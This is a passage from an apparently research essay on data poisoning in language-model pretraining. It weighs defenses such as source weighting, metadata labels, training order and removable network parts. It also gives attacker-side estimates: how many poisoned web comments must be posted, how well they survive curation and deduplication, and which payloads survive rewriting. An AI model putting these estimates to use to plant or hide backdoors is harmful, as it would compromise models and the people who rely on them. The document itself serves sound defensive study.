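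The figure of 250 is doubtful here because it comes from poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. If the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and, at the measured survival rates, would have to post over 200,000. Longer comments would reduce that number, though they might be easier to notice.

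Curation did little to separate planted text from natural text. Pages with their natural comments survived it 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Survival also didn't improve significantly when they had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters. The likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, and one short comment barely changes the score of a long article.

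Some ways of putting text on someone else's page do not get it into a crawl. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots and found no text ads. Browsers load ads separately, so the advertiser's words never reach the text that a crawler extracts.

Trust in a site is therefore too coarse a measure. If pages with comments survive curation about as often as other pages, about 2.4% of the web documents in a corpus (3.4% × 71.9%) contain text from commenters. A developer who accepts a respected site also accepts whatever its visitors wrote, and excluding every site with a comment form would remove the articles too. Developers can also check trusted sources less. Zhang and colleagues note that the developers of the first OLMo models did not filter Wikipedia for toxic text, so toxic poison would have had an easier path through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

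### Rewriting as a filter

To improve data quality, some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They planted the four attacks of Zhang and colleagues in pages that had passed every filter, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what remained of the poison on roughly 260 to 310 pages per attack.

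| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Pages that still had it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | the trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| A prompt repeated after a trigger | the word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | the harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

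An attacker who needs 250 documents to survive rewriting would have to get about 21,000 into the corpus if they contain gibberish, but only about 380 if they contain the biased claim. Rewriting therefore filters out strange strings much better than fluent assertions. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues described in ordinary prose would probably survive rewriting better than these artificial strings, because a faithful paraphrase keeps facts and names. Nobody seems to have tested that, and Graf and colleagues measured only what remained in the text, without training a model on it.

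By the compute formulas for forward passes, reading and rewriting an entire corpus with a model a tenth the size of the main one would take about 7% as much compute as pretraining. The developer also needs to store a link from each rewritten document to its original, because the rewritten text no longer matches any hash and a search for an attacker's wording won't find it.

### What curation keeps and discards

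Common Crawl's raw files contain the full code of each page and details of the request that fetched it, including the address and time. The page's code usually shows where the article ends and the comments begin. In the next step, software extracts plain text and discards most of the information about who wrote what.

Developers choose text-extraction software for its speed and its effect on model quality. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, extracted the text of their 15-trillion-token corpus from Common Crawl's raw files because this produced better models than using Common Crawl's ready-made text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that their extractor, trafilatura, and another called Resiliparse produced similar models, but Resiliparse ran eight times faster. Dolma 3 uses Resiliparse. When Graf and colleagues posted a comment on their own test site, Resiliparse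 returned a user name followed by the comment in plain text, with nothing to mark it as a visitor's.

Curation pipelines use web addresses mostly to keep unwanted sites out. FineWeb's blocklist removes adult content, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combines a list of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address. Such lists don't help against a poisoned comment on a respectable page.

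Removing duplicates then discards more of the record. For each group of near-identical pages, FineWeb keeps one at random, losing the addresses of the others and the number of sites that carried the text. Carlini and colleagues' idea of trusting only widely repeated content would need that number. RefinedWeb also drops repeated addresses from later crawls. Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier, which is impossible if the pipeline keeps only one copy.

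As with the K2-V2 corpus, the software compares whole pages, so it misses a comment that someone has pasted on many different ones. FineWeb describes each page by its sequences of five words and computes 112 hashes in 14 groups of eight. If *s* is the share of sequences that two pages have in common, the chance that the software matches them is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

At *s* = 0.75 the chance is 77%. For two 1,000-word pages that share only a 37-word comment, *s* is about 0.017 and the chance is less than one in a trillion. The first *Dolma* (2024) corpus also removed repeated paragraphs, which would catch a comment pasted word for word but miss one that the attacker rewords each time.

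Graf and colleagues tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline. *FLUX* (2026) describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as having largely the same core design, so the estimate from Graf and colleagues may hold roughly for other pipelines, though large AI companies also run private crawlers and filters.

A pipeline can keep information about each document's source. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million distinct texts. For each text, it kept a hash, the addresses, the collection times, the number of appearances, and links to different versions from the same address. Only 32% of the texts appeared in two or more crawls, so most records show a single visit. The pipeline extracted text using trafilatura, with comments excluded. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) showed that pretraining on news corpora can already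 use each article's address and country.

Recording the source of each passage would take more work, but comments are a good place to start. In the larger count, WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comment software, so a few detection rules applied before text extraction would cover most of them. The developer could then drop the comments or label them. Forums and wikis are harder, because strangers write the whole page and one person can hold many accounts. The check would also miss an attacker who owns a site, since all of the site's text comes from its owner.

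A label for comments would still narrow the search. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 2.4% is about 6 million. If an attacker's 250 documents all arrived through comments, they would be one in 25,000 of that group, compared with one in a million of the whole corpus. This is still too rare for methods that look for outliers among activations, but a developer could treat 6 million documents much more strictly than 260 million.

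## Weighting, labelling and ordering documents by source

The strictest way to handle pages with comments would be to delete the comments. Removing forums and wikis would discard much useful text. A developer who wants to keep such text but trust it less can give it less weight in the loss, label it, choose when the model trains on it, or confine what the model learns from it to a removable part of the network. These methods need only a document's source, so one pass over the data is enough.

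As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of any of these methods against a backdoor planted in pretraining. The evidence comes from research with other aims, such as speeding up training or removing dangerous knowledge.

### Counting doubtful documents less

Ordinary training gives every document's loss the same weight. With source weighting, the software multiplies each loss by a number that depends on where the document came from:

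total loss = Σ *w*(source of *x*) · loss(*x*), summed over the documents *x*.

An encyclopedia might get a weight of 1 and the open web 0.2. The multiplication takes almost no compute.

If a document's influence were proportional to its weight, 250 poisoned documents with a weight of 0.2 would count as 50, half the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. To match the effect of 250 at full weight, the attacker would have to place 1,250. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, that means posting about 31,500 comments instead of 6,300.

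Nobody has tested whether influence is proportional to weight, and there are reasons to doubt it. A weight mainly changes how fast the model learns from a document, not what it would learn in the end. Suppose the trigger appears in *p* poisoned documents with weight *w* and in *c* clean ones with weight 1. The prediction that minimizes the weighted loss gives the payload a probability of

*w*·*p* / (*w*·*p* + *c*).

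For a rare string, *c* is 0 and the probability is 1 at any weight above zero. A model that sees the trigger often enough will therefore learn the payload in full. If 250 clean documents also contain the trigger, a weight of 0.2 lowers the probability from 50% to 17%. Weighting should therefore help most against triggers that also occur in ordinary text.

Adam can also cancel the effect of down-weighting on parameters that get gradients almost only from poisoned documents, such as the vector for a rare token in the trigger. Multiplying all of those gradients by 0.2 leaves the parameter moving as far as before, because Adam divides the update by a running average of gradient size, which shrinks in the same proportion.

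Giving a document less weight still seems likely to provide some protection, because it is like lowering the learning rate for that document alone. In the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo required several times as many poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate as at the highest. Those runs changed the learning rate for clean examples too, so they are only indirect evidence.

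Sampling avoids both problems. The developer keeps each document from a doubtful source with probability 0.2 and gives the kept documents full weight. About 50 of the 250 poisoned documents remain, with a standard deviation of about six, regardless of the optimizer. However, the model never trains on the other 80% of the text from those sources.

There seems to be no direct measurement of how much capability a model loses when open web text is down-weighted, but *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough estimate. Its 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7% on ten tasks after training on 160 billion tokens and 56.7% after 240 billion. If 90% of a corpus is open web text with a weight of 0.2, the corpus counts for only 28% of its tokens. If each one-third cut in tokens lowers the score by one point, this cut would lower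 it by about three.

A three-point loss is large for a developer competing on benchmarks, and it would probably be larger on subjects that only the open web covers. But the loss depends on how much text the developer can spare. After down-weighting, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would still have the equivalent of about 240 tokens per parameter, well above the usual 20. A developer could also apply the low weight only to pages with comments, which make up about 2.4% of web documents. This would reduce the total weight of a corpus of any size by about 2%.

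The closest tested relative of source weighting is in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studied an agent's memory instead of its training. The agent answers questions by looking up stored notes, which the software ranks partly by how trusted their source is. Fabricated notes, all from an untrusted source, made up 1.2% of the store. Without a defense, the agent answered 30.0% of 120 questions correctly. Giving trust a small weight in the ranking raised this to only 31.7%, while a larger weight raised it to 47.5%.

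In another version of the test, 18.7% of the store was harmless text from untrusted sources. Weighting by trust still raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, but the agent didn't need any of that text to answer the questions. The test therefore doesn't measure the main drawback of distrusting a source, which is making less use of the useful text it contains.

A researcher could test this directly in pretraining by training the smallest model of Souly and colleagues with 250, 500, 1,250 and 2,500 poisoned documents at weights of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With three random seeds for each combination, the 48 runs would take about a tenth of the compute of a single run of the 13-billion-parameter model. If influence is proportional to weight, the four combinations in which the number of documents times the weight equals 250 will produce equally strong backdoors, and 250 documents at a weight of 0.2 will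 produce none.

### Labelling documents with their source

A label leaves the document's weight alone and tells the model where the text came from. Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, for metadata conditioning then cooldown. It has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, the software puts the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model reads the address but the loss covers only the document's own tokens.
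2. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without addresses, so that it also works when a prompt has none.

They compared several versions of the 1.6-billion-parameter model, each trained once on 160 billion tokens and tested without an address in the prompt.

| Training text | Average score on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7% |
| Addresses on every document | 50.3% |
| Addresses on a random 90% of documents | 56.4% |
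| Addresses for the first 90% of training only (MeCo) | 56.7% |
| MeCo with a random string in place of each address | 56.7% |

The labels therefore improved the model slightly, as much as 50% more text did, with almost no extra compute. The last row suggests that the meaning of an address matters little and that the model benefits from information about which documents belong together.

The labels also continued to affect the model after the unlabelled stage. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when a trivia site's address came first, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. It produced toxic text much less often when Wikipedia's address came first.

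As a defense, the developer could label every passage during pretraining as, say, "edited" or "comment", and always run the finished model with the "edited" label. If the model has learned that the payload belongs to comments, the trigger might do nothing. The labels would have to be special tokens that the software never produces from outside text. Otherwise an attacker could write the "comment" label on a web page that the agent reads.

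Leaving the label out of the prompt would probably not be enough. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, describe what a model trained with labels has to do when a prompt *x* has none. It has to infer the label *j* and then answer accordingly:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*y* | *x*, *j*) · p(*j* | *x*), summed over the labels *j*.

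If the trigger occurs only in poisoned comments, the trigger implies the label "comment". Then p(comment | *x*) is close to 1, and the model produces the payload as if the label were there.

Higuchi and colleagues tested how well models make this inference, using artificial languages with known grammars. Five yes-or-no labels determined which of 32 grammars produced each sentence. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence without its labels and measured how often it finished the sentence correctly.

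| Length of the prompt, in symbols | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |

Models trained with labels were almost useless on the shortest prompts, because training had never required them to infer the grammar from so few tokens. On longer prompts they caught up or did better. A backdoor weakened by a label might therefore not show up on a short prompt, but coding agents work with long prompts, and a distinctive trigger identifies its source in a few tokens. The poor performance on short prompts is also a drawback of labelling, though it may be much milder in real languages than in these grammars.

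### Would a backdoor stay tied to its label?

The harder question is what the model does when the trigger appears under the "edited" label, a combination that never occurred in training. A simple linear model shows why the answer is open:

strength of the payload = *a* · (trigger) + *b* · (comment label) + *c* · (both together).

Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Millions of harmless comments carry the label without the payload, so *b* is about 0. The poisoned comments have both features and the payload, so *a* + *c* = 1. No document shows the trigger under a trusted label, so any split between *a* and *c* fits the data equally well. Minimizing *a*² + *c*² to keep the coefficients small makes each of them one half, so the trigger would keep half its strength under the trusted label. In a real language model, it could keep anywhere from none to all of its strength.

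Clarke and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in fine-tuning, where clean examples showed the model which feature was the trigger. Here the harmless comments make the trigger, rather than the label, look like the cause, which is what the attacker wants.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how tightly pretraining ties facts to labels. They trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with the address, country and continent before each article. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, once for each of two countries. The 3-billion-parameter model moved toward the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of 1,700 pairs. An identical model trained without labels, but given the same labels in the test, did so in 21.4%. At 1 billion parameters the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. If pretraining ties ordinary facts to their labels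 this loosely, a payload learned from comments will probably leak to other labels, although the tie seems to grow stronger with model size.

A label could also make the model learn less from doubtful text in the first place. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a small effect of this kind. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages:

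1. The model trained on definitions, which said that a made-up name stood for a certain famous person, and on questions and answers about the made-up names. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new names, some with each string and all of them true. This stage had no questions, so nothing in it showed which string was reliable.

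Afterwards the model answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had carried the reliable string. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model would learn later. The effect appeared in models with about 1 billion parameters or more and was stronger in larger models. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so a developer watching it would not notice that the model was learning more from one kind.

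These definitions are much like the poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues, which stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact in ordinary prose. But the model learns which sources are reliable from how well each one predicts the rest of its training data, not from the developer. It learns to trust a forum whose posts are mostly accurate, and 250 poisoned posts are too few to change that. The attacker then benefits from the honest users' reputation, as does someone who buys a respected site's lapsed domain.

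New sources may not start at a disadvantage. In one test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom each made-up name stood for. Definitions tagged with a string the model had never seen before worked even better than those tagged with the reliable string, and the researchers can't explain why.

Even a model that knows which sources are good may not act on that knowledge. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave language models invented documents labelled with web addresses and asked factual questions about them. The instructions said to ignore untrustworthy sources, so when the only relevant document was fan fiction or an anonymous rant, the models should have declined to answer. Every model repeated the untrustworthy claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, yet all could correctly say which sources were better when asked. Models that reason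 at length before answering did much better, and the newest model tested dates from 2025, so current ones may have improved. The test covers only documents in the prompt, but models are probably no more discerning about text they absorbed in training, where they can no longer see the source.

To test whether labelling defends against a backdoor, a researcher could plant the gibberish backdoor in comments, label every passage by source, and measure the attack success rate with the "comment" label, with the "edited" label and with no label. The measurement should come after clean post-training, because Gao and colleagues did not study how their labels interact with it. The final 10% of training, which is unlabelled, could also let the backdoor in. If an attacker places 250 poisoned documents at random positions, about 25 would fall in that stage, too few to plant the gibberish backdoor on their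 own. An attacker who places 2,500 would have about 250 there, which could be enough. Using only trusted text in that stage would keep them out.

The experiment could include a version with harmless decoys, made-up strings that lead to odd but harmless responses under the "comment" label and to ordinary text under the "edited" label. The decoys would supply the missing combination in the linear model, and the model being trained might learn the rule that strange responses from comments don't apply elsewhere. We don't know whether it would extend that rule to the attacker's trigger.

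Developers can also use labels to trace a backdoor after someone has found it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents its own identifier and trained a model to name the document behind each answer. The model learned to do this reasonably well, even for documents absent from the examples used to teach it to cite. If this worked on a web corpus, a developer could prompt a backdoored model to cite its sources and start searching the corpus with those documents. Khalifa and colleagues also found a problem that applies to any label. Training software packs several documents into one sequence, and the model linked identifiers to the wrong text when it could look back from one document to the previous one.

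### Choosing when the model sees each source

Putting trusted text at the end of training means the model trains on clean data for a long time after the last poisoned document. This takes no extra compute, and in the MeCo experiments, putting the documents without web addresses last scored slightly better than scattering them through training. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted faded only slowly under clean training, and the usual schedule lowers the learning rate near the end, so the final text changes the model less than its length suggests.

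Gao and colleagues, like many developers, lower the learning rate along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, the rate at a point *u* of the way through training is

rate = peak · (1 + cos(π*u*)) / 2.

When training is 90% complete, the learning rate is about 2.4% of its peak. The sum of the rate over all steps is a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, and the last tenth of the steps contributes only about 0.16% of that sum. Trusted text placed there therefore changes the model very little. Raising the rate again for the trusted stage would help overwrite the backdoor, but it would also overwrite some of what the model learned from honest web pages. An experiment should therefore compare three runs on the same corpus: trusted text mixed in at random, trusted text last, and trusted text last with a raised learning rate. It should measure the attack success rate after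 post-training and the score on subjects that the trusted text doesn't cover.

The other way to use document order, suggested by the Pythia experiments, is to pack documents from one source into as few batches as possible. Nobody has tried this as a defense.

Suppose an attacker puts 250 documents on one forum with 40 million tokens of text. With batches of 4 million tokens, as for the smaller Olmo 3, grouping the forum's documents together puts them all in ten batches, each with about 25 poisoned documents. This reduces the number of poisoned steps from 250 to ten, but to a first approximation it does not weaken the attack. A batch's gradient is the average over its documents, so a step with 25 poisoned documents pushes the weights toward the backdoor about 25 times as hard as a step with one.

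Grouping helps only where this approximation fails. The Pythia batches were at least 10% poison, which made the steps large enough for later documents in a batch to be redundant. Here the poison is 1% of each batch. Adam may do more to make grouping effective, through the same feature that weakens source weighting. Each step moves a parameter that only poisoned documents affect by about the same distance, regardless of the gradient's size, so ten steps would move it much less than 250 steps would.

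An attacker can avoid this by posting on many sites. In a corpus of 260 million documents, about 6 million pages have comments. If those pages averaged 1,000 tokens and the developer grouped them together, they would fill 1,500 batches. The 250 poisoned documents would land in about 230 of those batches, almost as many as without grouping. The method therefore works only against an attacker who relies on one or a few sites.

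Too much grouping also damages the model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of code alone, and its average on nine general multiple-choice tests fell from 68.4% to 38.7%. Ten batches of forum posts are a thousandth of that amount and should do little harm, but sorting an entire corpus by source would be risky. A small experiment could settle whether grouping helps by spreading the same 250 documents over 250, 50 or 10 batches, with the same optimizer and clean text.

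### Keeping each source in its own part of the network

The most direct way to use provenance is to control which parameters a document can change. The developer can then remove those parameters, along with whatever the source taught the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removes unwanted knowledge this way, using a method called selective gradient masking. The method reserves a small part of every layer and treats documents in three ways. In the table, "doubtful" refers to the subject being removed, but a developer could apply the method to an untrusted source instead.

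| Document | Parts of the network that process it | Parts that it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | all | only the reserved part |
| Trusted | all except the reserved part | only the main part |
| Unclassified | all | all |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish for one epoch, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units per layer for Spanish. The method coped surprisingly well with mistakes in the labels. When they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled, the final model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Only 0.7% of the missed text had leaked into the main part of the network, whereas all of it would have with filtering. Leakage also fell as models grew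 from 8 to 64 million parameters.

This is likely because unclassified Spanish resembles the Spanish the model already handles with the reserved part, so training on it mostly updates that part too. If poison behaved the same way, 250 missed documents would have the effect of about two. But a poisoned post is mostly ordinary English with a short payload, so nothing would steer its updates to the reserved part unless the model had already learned the same trigger there from labelled documents.

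For comments, the labels would be reliable if the developer recorded who wrote each passage. No comment, poisoned or not, would then update the main part of the network. The method wouldn't work for the open web as a whole, because zeroing the reserved part would delete most of what the model had learned. Shilov and colleagues' second experiment targeted a more suitable share of the data. They removed knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text, from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The loss in performance was equivalent to training with 5% to 6% less compute.

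In that experiment, the removed knowledge also took as long to relearn as if a strict filter had kept it out of the training data. Fine-tuning on biology text restored it after 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Resistance to relearning matters for backdoors because Hu and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can make a dormant backdoor usable. A method that only hid the backdoor might therefore fail when the model is fine-tuned.

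The models in both experiments are tiny by current standards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used a related method on models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, but it added the removable parts to finished models and kept the other parameters fixed. A backdoor from pretraining would be in the fixed parameters, so removing the added parts would not remove it.

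FlexOlmo separates sources on a larger scale. It is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers each contain several blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each token. Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on a trillion tokens of web text and froze it. They then trained a separate expert for each of seven further sources, including news, code and Reddit, using 50 billion tokens per source. Each expert was trained to work with the frozen base, so the developer can add or remove one without retraining.

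The full model scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the base. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts scored 46.3 with the same training compute and 51.5 with twice the compute and all the data, so the separation did little to lower the score. Removing the news expert lowered the score on writing news and hardly affected anything else. However, a version with three active experts used 2.5 times as much compute as a single model to produce answers.

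If someone discovered a backdoor that came from Reddit, the developer could remove the Reddit expert the same day. No other method here repairs a finished model that quickly. The developer could also run suspicious prompts with and without each expert, and look for commands that the agent issues only when a particular expert is present. Until someone notices the backdoor, it still works, and the router will probably send the trigger to the expert that learned it.

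FlexOlmo was designed to protect the owners of private data, so it trains a frozen base on web text and puts the private data in removable experts. Poison in the web text would therefore stay in the model whichever experts the developer removed. A defender would want the reverse, a base trained on trusted text and removable experts trained on the rest. If a tenth of the 5.93 trillion tokens behind the smaller Olmo 3 came from trusted sources, a 7-billion-parameter base would have about 85 tokens per parameter, more than enough by the usual rule of thumb. It is unclear whether experts trained on trillions of tokens of web text could make up for the gaps in that base's training, since Shi and colleagues froze the base's attention layers and trained each expert on only 50 billion tokens.

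The same experiment could test both methods. A researcher would plant a backdoor in one source, remove that source's parameters, and check whether the backdoor survives, first immediately and then after clean post-training. The most informative version would let some of the poisoned documents, perhaps 10%, enter under a trusted source's name. If the backdoor then survives removal only when those mislabelled documents would have been enough to plant it alone, separation is as good as an otherwise perfect filter that misses the same 10%. If it survives when there are too few of them to plant it alone, the reserved parameters have helped the main part of the network learn the trigger, and the method is worse than deleting the source.
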